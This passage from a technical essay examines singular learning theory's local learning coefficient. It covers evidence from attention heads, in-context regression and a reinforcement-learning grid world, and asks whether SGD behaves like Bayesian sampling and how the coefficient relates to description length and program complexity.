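Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of language model. To determine each head's function independently of the LLC, they replaced its output with its average (mean ablation) and examined the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 text samples, whose predictions worsened most. They identified two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which store common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps.

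The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, grouped the heads by type. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads with confidence from the final values alone. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences ended with higher LLCs, and heads that follow a short rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower ones. Sixteen heads is a small sample, though, and earlier work had already identified the previous-token and induction heads.

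Measuring LLCs on different data produced stronger evidence. Repeated names and syntax are common in computer code, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on ordinary text, and heads storing sequences rare in code to have lower ones. The measurements matched both expectations. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common there. Ablation supported this interpretation, since the model's predictions that depended most on that head involved more punctuation and special characters.

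The two heads also developed at different times. On code, the specialized head's LLC peaked several thousand steps after the other's. When Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn, the remaining head's in-context learning appeared at about the time its own LLC peaked.

Wang and colleagues also discovered a circuit for more complicated sequences. They used the output of a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple sequences, as test data. From LM3 onwards, the first-layer multigram heads had lower LLCs on this data relative to their LLCs on ordinary text. This was surprising because ablation indicated that these heads were involved in multigram prediction throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to passing information to multigram heads in the second layer.

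They tested the guess by disrupting that connection for a second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, the disruption increased the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. One of the first-layer heads was completing words such as "transactions" at 8,500 steps, but by the end it was helping with brackets.

These are the clearest cases in which the LLC led researchers to something they didn't already know, though other methods had to confirm it. Ablation takes much less compute than estimating the LLC, at one pass through the data per head, and it could plausibly have revealed the specialization in code directly. It would have helped less with the circuit, because the first-layer heads had looked unchanged under ablation.

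Training data can influence specialization in simpler tasks too. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which also uses the LLC, studies networks trained to sort numbers. The typical gap between neighbouring numbers and how much the gaps vary determine whether the attention heads develop into different specialized types.

### Generalizing first and memorizing later

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where a network loses an ability to generalize. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters each on sequences of 16 input-output pairs with eight-dimensional inputs. Each sequence came from one of $M$ fixed linear functions, called tasks. They varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a model on an unlimited supply of new tasks.

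The network can predict well in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which treats the task as an arbitrary linear function and estimates it from the context, so it also works on new tasks. Or it can memorize the $M$ tasks and average them, weighted by how well each fits the context. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse on new tasks. At intermediate $M$, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved towards averaging the memorized tasks, so its error on new tasks fell and later rose.

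Madhur Panwar and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2024. Carroll and colleagues explain it by the singular model selection principle. Ridge regression is simpler than memorizing but fits less well, so the posterior switches from one to the other near the point where $n/\log n$ equals $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$, the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss.

This ratio also suggests why $M$ matters. Storing $M$ tasks takes up to $8M$ numbers, so $\Delta\lambda$ should grow with $M$. The gap $\Delta L$ should shrink, because averaging over many tasks is nearly the same as ridge regression. If doubling $M$ doubled $\Delta\lambda$ and halved $\Delta L$, the change would need slightly more than four times as much data. For large $M$, training would end before the change happened. Fully trained transformers do stay close to ridge regression when $M$ is large.

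Carroll and colleagues report that LLC estimates for the two solutions support this explanation. The estimates test a necessary part of it, since the explanation fails if the memorizing solution has the lower LLC. But they were made after the phenomenon was known, and they don't rule out that ridge regression comes first simply because gradient descent learns it faster. Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy proposed a speed-based model for a related classification task, in which the network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorizes answers. One could separate the two explanations by looking for a simpler solution that gradient descent learns slowly.

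### An agent in a grid world

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Regret, the gap between the best achievable average return and the agent's own, replaces the loss. They proved that, under suitable conditions, the free energy of a posterior over agents has the same two leading terms as before, where $n$ is now the number of episodes. From this they predicted that, in ordinary training, regret would stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

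In one experiment, a mouse looks for cheese on an $11\times11$ grid. Reaching it after $T$ steps earns a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one, so shorter paths earn more. With probability $\alpha$ the cheese can be anywhere, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them.

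Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 training runs with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$. They chose the values at which the largest share of runs went through two transitions.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Mean rise in regret among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.42 | 5.65 | 0.028 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.17 | 47.04 | 0.126 |
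| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 | 0.329 |

Both predictions held, and the phases are fairly distinct. If the estimates were normally distributed, an estimate from phase 2 would exceed an estimate from phase 3 about 2% of the time. The first prediction wasn't very risky, because researchers had already seen plateaus and sudden improvements in reinforcement learning. The second is more informative, although the LLC had already behaved the same way in supervised learning. The theory predicts only the direction of each change, so the values themselves don't test it.

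The last column shows how far the samples were from the trained agent. The sampler used $n\beta=1{,}000$, so each estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret. An optimal agent earns an average return of about 0.86 under these settings, so the sampled agents in phase 3 lost about 38% of the optimal return. The measurement therefore covers much more than the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights.

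At this scale the estimates partly depend on how much return an agent can lose, because its return can't fall below zero. But the phase 1 agent reaches cheese in the corner, which earns it an average return of at least 0.27. If agents in every phase lost the same share of their return, the estimates for phases 3 and 1 would differ by a factor of about three at most. They differ by a factor of nearly 12, so the later policies are more sensitive to changes in the weights. Adding noise to the weights and recording the loss of return might show the same ordering with a fraction of the computation. Elliott and colleagues' main results compare the LLC with regret and the policy, but don't include this baseline or a Hessian statistic.

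The theorem doesn't strictly cover these agents either. It assumes that some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. The network computes its action probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so every agent it can represent sometimes moves the wrong way. For phases 1 and 2, which aren't optimal, the theorem also requires a form of relatively finite variance that has to be verified separately.

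The LLC also didn't provide the timing of the transitions. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of gradient steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2 with a formula that uses only the training settings:

$$687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}-180.2.$$

The fitted formula gives about 990 steps for $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$, and its worst error is 9.1%. The sign of its first term is hard to reconcile with the selection principle. Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger $\alpha$ gives the agent more incentive to leave phase 1. A larger difference in regret should make the posterior switch earlier, but in the formula the move comes about 69 steps later for each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$.

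In every run, the estimated LLC also declined gradually during phase 3 while the policy stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy, though the predictions they derived cover only rises in the LLC. The regression transformer's LLC similarly fell in the late stages of training, after its main ability had formed.

### Checks by other authors

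Lakkapragada measured the LLC in linear networks, where the exact value is known, using two weight matrices, 100 inputs and 100 outputs. When the hidden layer has $r$ units and the network uses all of them, the exact value is $100r-r^2/2$, which is 950 for $r=10$ and 3,750 for $r=50$. Lakkapragada plotted the estimates against $r$ and fitted a quadratic, the form of the exact formula. This adds to the earlier accuracy tests, which also covered only linear networks.

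Results on nonlinear networks from outside the Timaeus group are less favourable. SGLD underestimated the coefficient for small polynomial networks and gave a low estimate for Lakkapragada's memorizing ReLU network. These experiments don't directly contradict the transformer studies, which used different architectures and sampler settings, but they mean that a low estimate alone is poor evidence that a network has found a simple or general solution.

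## Whether a Bayesian theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern a probability distribution over all parameter settings, given $n$ observations. Training produces a single setting, which the optimizer reaches by many small steps from one random initialization, and the theorems don't cover this process. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and Elliott and colleagues call its relation to SGD training conjectural. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a co-author of many of the LLC papers, says that if the posterior changes qualitatively as data accumulate, one might expect something similar during training and can then check for it. But he calls the inference "not a theoretically justified step".

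### Training steps are not samples

The posterior changes only when the data change. A network trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images keeps changing, while the posterior for those images stays the same. Even in a single pass over fresh data, where steps and observations increase together, the network's path depends on factors that do not affect the posterior.

One simple example is a linear unit with output $abx$, inputs and noise of variance one, and a true coefficient of 0.1. When gradient descent on the population loss starts at $a=b=\delta$ and takes very small steps, the product $ab$ stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly. It reaches half its final value when the learning rate times the number of steps equals $5\log(0.1/\delta^2-1)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, that takes about 3,450 steps from $\delta=0.01$ and 8,060 steps from $\delta=0.0001$. If $\delta=0$, the product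 stays at zero. The posterior begins to rule out a zero coefficient after a few hundred observations, regardless of $\delta$.

The analogy between steps and samples works better in linear regression. In a direction with curvature $h$, gradient descent from zero covers a fraction $1-e^{-h\tau}$ of the distance to the optimum, where $\tau$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. With $n$ samples, the posterior mean under a standard normal prior covers a fraction $nh/(nh+1)$. Both fit the high-curvature directions first, so $\tau$ corresponds roughly to $n$. This may be why stages in training often resemble Bayesian ones, but the argument doesn't apply to models with plateaus like the one above.

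### SGD as an approximate sampler

SGLD, the sampler used to estimate the LLC, adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step, while SGD has only the noise that comes from using random batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), by Samuel Smith and Quoc Le, gives the condition under which SGD would, like SGLD, sample from a tempered posterior, at a temperature set by the noise: the covariance of the gradient noise must be the same everywhere and equal in all directions.

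Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, allow the noise to differ between directions. They assume that

- the noise is Gaussian,
- its covariance is constant over the region that SGD explores,
- the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and
- the loss there is a quadratic bowl with a positive definite Hessian $H$.

With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and batches of $m$ examples, SGD then settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. If $C$ is the covariance of the gradient between single examples, the covariance $\Sigma$ of this Gaussian satisfies

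$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{m}C.$$

The learning rate that brings this distribution closest to the posterior, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, is $2md/(n\,\mathrm{tr}\,C)$.

How close is that? When the model can reproduce the true distribution and the loss is a negative log likelihood, $C$ equals $H$ at the optimum. The equation then gives $\Sigma=(\eta/2m)$ times the identity, so SGD spreads equally in every direction. The posterior has covariance $H^{-1}/n$ and spreads further in flatter directions. With two parameters, 10,000 observations and batches of 100, the best learning rate is 0.0396:

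| Curvature | Variance under the posterior | Variance under SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

At this learning rate, the average total excess loss has the correct value, $d/2$, only because the rate was chosen to produce it. At any other fixed rate, it is $n\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(4m)$, which measures curvature rather than $\lambda$.

Multiplying the gradient by $(2m/n)C^{-1}$ instead of a single learning rate would give the exact posterior under the same four assumptions. But a singular model has directions in which both $H$ and $C$ are zero, so $C^{-1}$ doesn't exist. The posterior spreads along these directions, limited only by the prior, while SGD has no noise in them and doesn't move. Mandt and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, so their result doesn't cover singular models.

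*Math for AI safety* argues that Bayesian learning and SGD are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule. Their derivation concerns the form of a single update and does not show how the endpoints of many training runs are distributed.

### A million trained networks

One can also measure how often SGD reaches each function, without a theory of its noise. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data, each from a new random initialization. They stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors and recorded how the network labeled a small test set. They counted two networks as the same function if their test labels matched. The frequency of each function estimates its probability under SGD.

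They compared this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. Nobody can do that directly, so they estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach. In their main test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

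Skewed probabilities like these may explain the agreement. If one function takes up vastly more of the weight space than another, more initializations probably lead to it too, whatever the details of the optimizer. The match should then weaken when the differences in volume are smaller. Mingard and colleagues checked this by randomizing 20% of the training labels, with a test set of 50:

| Training labels | Average test error, posterior | Average test error, optimizer | Share of the optimizer's probability on functions that both methods found |
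|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.61% | 1.88% | 97.7% |
| 20% random | 5.80% | 13.4% | 24.3% |

With noisy labels, the optimizer still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended at other functions.

The agreement on correct labels held for other optimizers and, more loosely, for convolutional networks on clothing images and a recurrent network on film reviews. The posterior can't account for some remaining differences. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. With squared error loss, larger batches lowered the average error instead. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is fair on a scale of $10^{30}$ functions, but a doubling of the error rate matters to anyone training a network.

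Joar Skalse, a co-author who is also a critic of singular learning theory, takes these results as a reason not to fault the theory for being Bayesian when networks are trained by SGD. He thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling, and that the theory's real weakness is how little it explains about the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes.

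I think this reads too much into the experiment. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is roughly a product of 100 per-image error rates. Agreement over hundreds of functions therefore reflects agreement about which few digits are ambiguous. The comparison also doesn't involve $\lambda$ or anything else inside the network. Two networks that label the 100 images identically count as one function, even if their internal structures and LLCs differ.

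### How batch noise differs from a sampler's noise

If the earlier unit $abx$ has a true coefficient of 1, every point on the curve $ab=1$ is optimal, and the posterior spreads along the curve. SGD, however, stops at the first point it reaches on the curve if the labels contain no noise, because every example's gradient is zero there. With small steps, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training, so the initialization alone determines the endpoint. A run from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and a run from $(2,\,0.1)$ ends near $(2.06,\,0.49)$.

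Noisy labels keep SGD moving, but it doesn't move as a sampler would. If $g$ is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $ab$, one step of size $\eta$ multiplies the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$. When the steps are small, the imbalance can only shrink, so SGD drifts towards $(1,1)$, where the trace of the Hessian is lowest. With label noise of variance one, batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 70,000 steps. The LLC $\lambda$ is 1/2 everywhere on the curve, so it can't explain this drift.

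The noise need not be Gaussian either. Suppose one example in 1,000 has a very large gradient. With batches of 32, about 97% of steps include no such example, and the other 3% move the weights much further. The average over a large enough batch would be approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, but 32 examples are too few here.

### Barriers between basins

The relative posterior weight of two basins depends on their free energies, however high the barrier between them, but a training run has to cross that barrier to move from one to the other. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so they claim only a local match with the posterior.

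Suppose the gradient noise has variance one in every direction, the learning rate is $\eta=0.01$, and the batch size is $m=100$. SGD then behaves like a sampler at the temperature of a posterior for $2m/\eta=20{,}000$ observations, whatever the size of the dataset. If the curvature is about one at both the bottom of the basin and the top of the ridge, SGD takes about 300 billion steps to cross a barrier of just 0.001 in the average loss.

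In the toy model of superposition, many of Chen and colleagues' SGD runs stayed at the 5-gon, even though it had almost no posterior probability at their sample size. So the strong claim, that how often SGD ends in a region matches that region's posterior probability, is false in at least one network.

Networks that memorize are a less clear case. Dmitry Vaintrob argues that explaining why networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize requires distinguishing SGD from sampling from the posterior. Skalse replies that a posterior also gives the memorizing solution some weight, so one would have to compare how often SGD and the posterior produce it. He is right that the test requires this comparison. Two thirds of Lakkapragada's modular-addition networks never grokked during training. If the general solution had a $\lambda$ lower by 10, then with 1,124 training pairs the posterior would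 favour it by about $10^{30}$ to one, constants aside, and that failure rate would refute the link between SGD and the posterior. But no one has established the size of the difference in $\lambda$, or even its sign.

### What the shared loss surface allows

SGD and the posterior use the same loss function, and a change of weights that leaves the loss the same does so whether a sampler or an optimizer reached those weights. An LLC estimate at a trained network therefore validly measures the loss surface there, and a researcher can compare it with the network's structure without assuming that training is Bayesian. Predictions about selection do require a link between SGD and the posterior, whether the prediction is that training favors a lower $\lambda$ at equal loss or that it moves from one solution to another near a particular value of $n/\log n$.

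Degeneracy also affects the speed of training, but not through $\lambda$ alone. Gradient descent in small steps reduces the loss like $1/\tau^2$ instead of exponentially both for $K=w^4$ ($\lambda=1/4$) and for $K=a^2b^2$ ($\lambda=1/2$) when training starts with $a=b$. Ignoring sampling noise and the multiplicity, the posterior's average excess loss is $\lambda/n$, so it is twice as large for the second $K$ as for the first.

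### Theories that put λ into the dynamics

*Almost Bayesian*, by Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker, is the most direct attempt to derive a role for $\lambda$ in SGD. It treats late training as diffusion through a porous medium whose pores are the low-loss parameter settings. A particle diffusing in open water moves a distance proportional to $t^{1/2}$ in time $t$. In a porous medium it moves more slowly, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker give the exponent as $d_s/(2\lambda)$. The spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast the volume visited by SGD grows. They prove that $d_s\le\lambda$ at long times when the learning rate is small.

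They then measured how far the weights of several networks moved late in training:

| Network | Estimated $\lambda$ | Fitted $d_s$ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |

Power laws fit the movement with $R^2$ of 0.98 or more, but this doesn't test the role of $\lambda$. The fit gives only the exponent, and $d_s$ is then calculated as the exponent times $2\lambda$, so checking that $d_s\le\lambda$ is the same as checking that the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The reported correlation between average $\lambda$ and total movement, across networks trained on handwritten digits, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the diffusion model.

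The theory also predicts where SGD settles. Within a region where $\lambda$ is constant, the density is proportional to $e^{-L_n(w)/D}$, with

$$D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale at which one averages over the details of the surface. This is a tempered posterior, apart from the prior, with a temperature that depends on $\lambda$. To test it, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of runs in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples. SGD favoured one cluster more than the samples did. After they corrected for temperature with $\xi=0.5$, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009.

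But Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by how well the theory fitted the SGD results, so part of the agreement comes from that choice. The formula also holds only inside a region of constant $\lambda$ and doesn't determine how much probability each region gets, which is what the clusters measure. SGLD crosses barriers as poorly as SGD does, so it is a doubtful stand-in for the posterior here. They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam and that it assumes SGD approaches a steady state.

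*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which SGLD has already reached zero loss on a fixed dataset. It finds that SGLD is then pulled from less singular parts of the zero-loss set towards more singular ones, and that the pull grows without limit close to them. The function $K=\tfrac12a^2b^2$, whose zero set is a cross, shows why. Near the line $b=0$, at distance $a$ from the crossing, noise of temperature $T$ gives $b$ a variance of $T/a^2$. The average force on $a$ is therefore $-T/a$, which points towards the crossing and becomes infinite there.

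SGD on the unit $abx$ with a true coefficient of zero has the same $K$. With label noise of variance one, its average movement per step is about $-\eta^2a/(2m)$. This movement is also toward the crossing, but it weakens as $a$ shrinks. Without label noise, there is no movement. A result about Langevin noise can therefore be right about the direction of SGD's movement but wrong about its strength, which determines whether a run reaches the singularity in a realistic time.

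### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test needs two kinds of solution with equal population loss, different known values of $\lambda$ and a similar Hessian trace, so that a preference for low curvature can't be mistaken for a preference for low $\lambda$. The labels should be noisy, since batch noise otherwise vanishes at the solutions. One would train a few hundred networks at each setting and count how many end at each kind of solution. The first set of runs would vary $n$ with the number of steps, batch size and learning rate fixed, and the second would vary the ratio of batch size to learning rate with $n$ fixed.

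Suppose the two solutions' coefficients differ by 1.5. If SGD follows the posterior, ten times as much data should multiply the odds of the simpler solution by about 32, raising its share of runs from 50% to 97%. If SGD is a sampler with its own temperature, the odds should not depend on $n$, but should change by that factor when the ratio of batch size to learning rate rises tenfold. If changing $n$ and changing the ratio both have no effect, $\lambda$ doesn't govern which solution SGD selects, at least in that model. Half the runs should start near each solution to test whether the final counts depend on the starting point. If they do, the runs haven't reached a steady state, and the sampling picture fails regardless of $\lambda$.

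## The learning coefficient, description length and simplicity

Researchers often call a solution with a low $\lambda$ simple. The word is justified if "simple" means "describable in few bits", because $\lambda$ determines how the number of bits needed to describe good weights grows with the required accuracy. The minimum description length principle (MDL) applies this sense of simplicity to statistics by preferring the model that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. The word is harder to justify if "simple" means that a short program computes the function.

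### Two-part codes

Any probability distribution $p$ over possible data defines a code in which the data $x$ take about $-\log_2p(x)$ bits. A sender and a receiver who share a network architecture can therefore use a two-part code, in which the sender first specifies the weights, then sends the data in the code those weights define.

The sender needs to specify the weights only up to some tolerated excess loss $\varepsilon$. Settings that good have prior probability $V(\varepsilon)$, so picking out their region takes about $-\log_2V(\varepsilon)$ bits. By the volume law, this is about $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ plus a constant when $m=1$. The imperfect weights then waste up to $n\varepsilon$ on the data, measured in natural-log units of 1.44 bits. With $\lambda=10$ and 10,000 observations, and leaving out the constant, the costs in bits are:

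| Tolerated excess loss | Specifying the weights | Waste on the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 | 144 | 211 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 14 | 114 |
| 0.00001 | 166 | 0.1 | 166 |

Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives $\varepsilon=\lambda/n$, and the total then grows like $\lambda\log n$.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove this for a specific code, which is longer than a code based on the true distribution by $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded random term. The proof assumes that the model can realize the true distribution, that observations are independent, and that there are finitely many outcomes, whose probabilities all stay above a positive minimum. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and partly address it by treating each full context window as one observation.

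The free energy has the same leading terms and is also a code length. The marginal likelihood is a probability distribution over whole datasets, so $F_n/\log2$ is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the corresponding code, which never specifies any weights. Comparing regions of parameter space by free energy therefore amounts to comparing message lengths. In the earlier example, where the simpler region's loss was 0.01 higher and its $\lambda$ was 10 lower, using that region shortens the message by 85 bits at 1,000 observations and lengthens it by 146 bits at 20,000.

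### The cost of halving an error

To halve the tolerated error, the sender has to pick out a smaller region. The extra cost is

$$\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V(\varepsilon/2)}\approx\lambda-(m-1)\log_2\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The last term vanishes as $\varepsilon\to0$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. In a regular model, that's half a bit per parameter. For the bowl $a^2+b^2$, reaching an error of $10^{-6}$ takes 20.3 bits and the next halving takes 1 more. For the cross $a^2b^2$, reaching the same error takes 7.0 bits and the next halving takes 0.44 more. The number of bits per halving slowly approaches 0.5 as the error shrinks.

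Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already connected description length with the loss surface in their 1997 paper *Flat Minima*. A network at a flat minimum needs fewer bits because its weights can be stated less precisely. For one weight with $K=\tfrac12hw^2$ and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of bits needed is $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)+\tfrac12\log_2h$ plus a constant. Dividing the curvature $h$ by 100 saves a fixed 3.3 bits, but each halving of $\varepsilon$ still adds half a bit. If $K=w^4$, each halving adds only a quarter of a bit.

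Urdshals and colleagues point out that classical treatments of MDL assume regular models. In these models, every solution has the same $\lambda$, so only lower-order terms such as curvature can distinguish them. In singular models $\lambda$ varies too, but curvature can still matter more until the error is very small. For example, dividing the curvature of 1,000 weights by 100 saves 3,322 bits. Lowering $\lambda$ by 100 saves 100 bits each time the error is halved, so it takes about 33 halvings to save as much.

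### Compressing language models

Rounding the weights to a grid is a practical way to shorten the first part of the message. With $n_q$ levels, each weight takes $\log_2n_q$ bits. Urdshals and colleagues require the volume of a grid cell to be at most the volume of the region with excess loss up to $\varepsilon$. For $d$ weights, this gives roughly

$$\log_2n_q\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

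They present this argument as less formal than the theorem, and it can fail because a cell with the right volume may have the wrong shape. The argument works for $K=a^2b^2$ at the origin. For $K=a^2$ with $b$ free, it gives $\tfrac14\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight, but a grid with the same spacing for both weights needs twice that, since the spacing has to be fine enough for $a$. An efficient code would use no bits for $b$.

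The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, Urdshals and colleagues clipped the weights to a range chosen to minimize the loss and rounded them to equally spaced values. They then found the smallest $n_q$ that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend near there, and other tolerances gave similar results. They compared this with other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

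| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Levels needed rise linearly, $R^2\ge0.98$ on selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Levels needed rise, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorizing weight matrices into smaller ones | Share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
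| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

These are by far the largest networks in which researchers have compared the LLC with an independent measurement. The results suggest that the estimates still reflect a real property of the network at billions of parameters, where no exact value is available, but they are weaker evidence that this property is $\lambda$.

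One reason is that both the LLC and the number of levels rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily through a run will be highly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the levels against the training step gives similar curves. Comparing models at the same step of different training runs would be a better test.

Curvature is another possible explanation, as it was for ResNet18. With the sampler settings $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$, the estimate mostly reflects curvature in directions where it is well below 10. Rounding with a small spacing $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/24$, so a larger Hessian trace would raise both the LLC estimate and the number of levels needed, even if the exact $\lambda$ stayed the same. The experiments don't include the trace as a baseline.

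The size of the effect also doesn't fit the formula. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, raising $\lambda$ by 100 in a model with a billion weights should add only $10^{-7}$ bits per weight, while going from 100 levels to 102 adds 0.03. A loss increase of 0.5 is probably far too large for the volume law to apply. Urdshals and colleagues also list unrealistic values for large networks as a problem with current LLC estimates.

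### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. Changing the universal computer changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the function. The definition doesn't refer to a network or its parameters.

The learning coefficient, in contrast, depends on how the model parameterizes a function. The zero function's $\lambda$ is 1/2 with one tanh unit, 2/3 with two and 5 with 100, while its Kolmogorov complexity stays the same. Conversely, functions of very different complexity can have the same $\lambda$. In the model $y=wx$ plus noise, $\lambda=1/2$ whether the true $w$ is zero or a random number with 1,000 decimal digits, although the second function takes about 3,300 more bits to write down. The two measures differ because $\lambda$ is the rate at which the description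 grows as the error shrinks, while Kolmogorov complexity is the total length of an exact description.

### Programs as singularities

In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) connect the two ideas by making programs the parameters of a statistical model. A Turing machine is a table that lists what to write, which state to enter and where to move for each combination of symbol and state. A universal Turing machine simulates any such table. Clift and colleagues replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution, and the universal machine draws a fresh sample each time it reads the entry. Ordinary programs are then isolated points in a continuous space, and a task given by inputs and correct outputs defines a loss on that space.

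Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, use this construction to connect a program's structure with the geometry of the loss. Their main example is a program that accepts strings containing the letter A and rejects other strings of A's and B's. With three symbols and two states, its table has 30 free parameters. They run the program for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. Of the 30 possible kinds of single reading error, 24 never change the output, and the Hessian has rank 4.

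The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is at most 4, because every output stays correct as long as the six next-state entries are right and the machine always moves right after reading a B in the rejecting state. These conditions fix eight of the 30 parameters and leave the other 22 free. The rank of the Hessian gives $\lambda\ge2$. A regular model with 30 parameters would have $\lambda=15$.

The example also shows how $\lambda$ relates to program length. Clift and colleagues connect $\lambda$ to Kolmogorov complexity, and one direction is intuitive: a program that uses few entries leaves the others free, which keeps $\lambda$ low. But a long program can also have a low $\lambda$ if it tolerates errors. Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program can correct any $C$ errors among $d_J$ allowed kinds, then

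$$\lambda\le\frac{d_J}{2(C+1)}$$

in the restricted model where only those kinds of error occur. The restriction is needed because an error in writing the final state can change the output with no later step to correct it. The bound can be loose. For the 24 harmless kinds of error above, it gives 6, but fixing just two of those parameters already keeps every output correct, so $\lambda\le1$ in that restricted model.

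Two programs that compute the same function can have different values of $\lambda$, and the posterior then favours the one with the lower value. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. They compare two machines on the letter-A task, but they work out the coefficient for both in only one direction, where it is 1/2 for each, so this pair doesn't demonstrate a preference.

The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one with a built-in lookup table that lets it skip part of a program and return the answer directly, so any structure in that part has no effect on the loss. A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect Kolmogorov complexity, but they know of no similar theorem for the geometry.

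### Counting parameters per function

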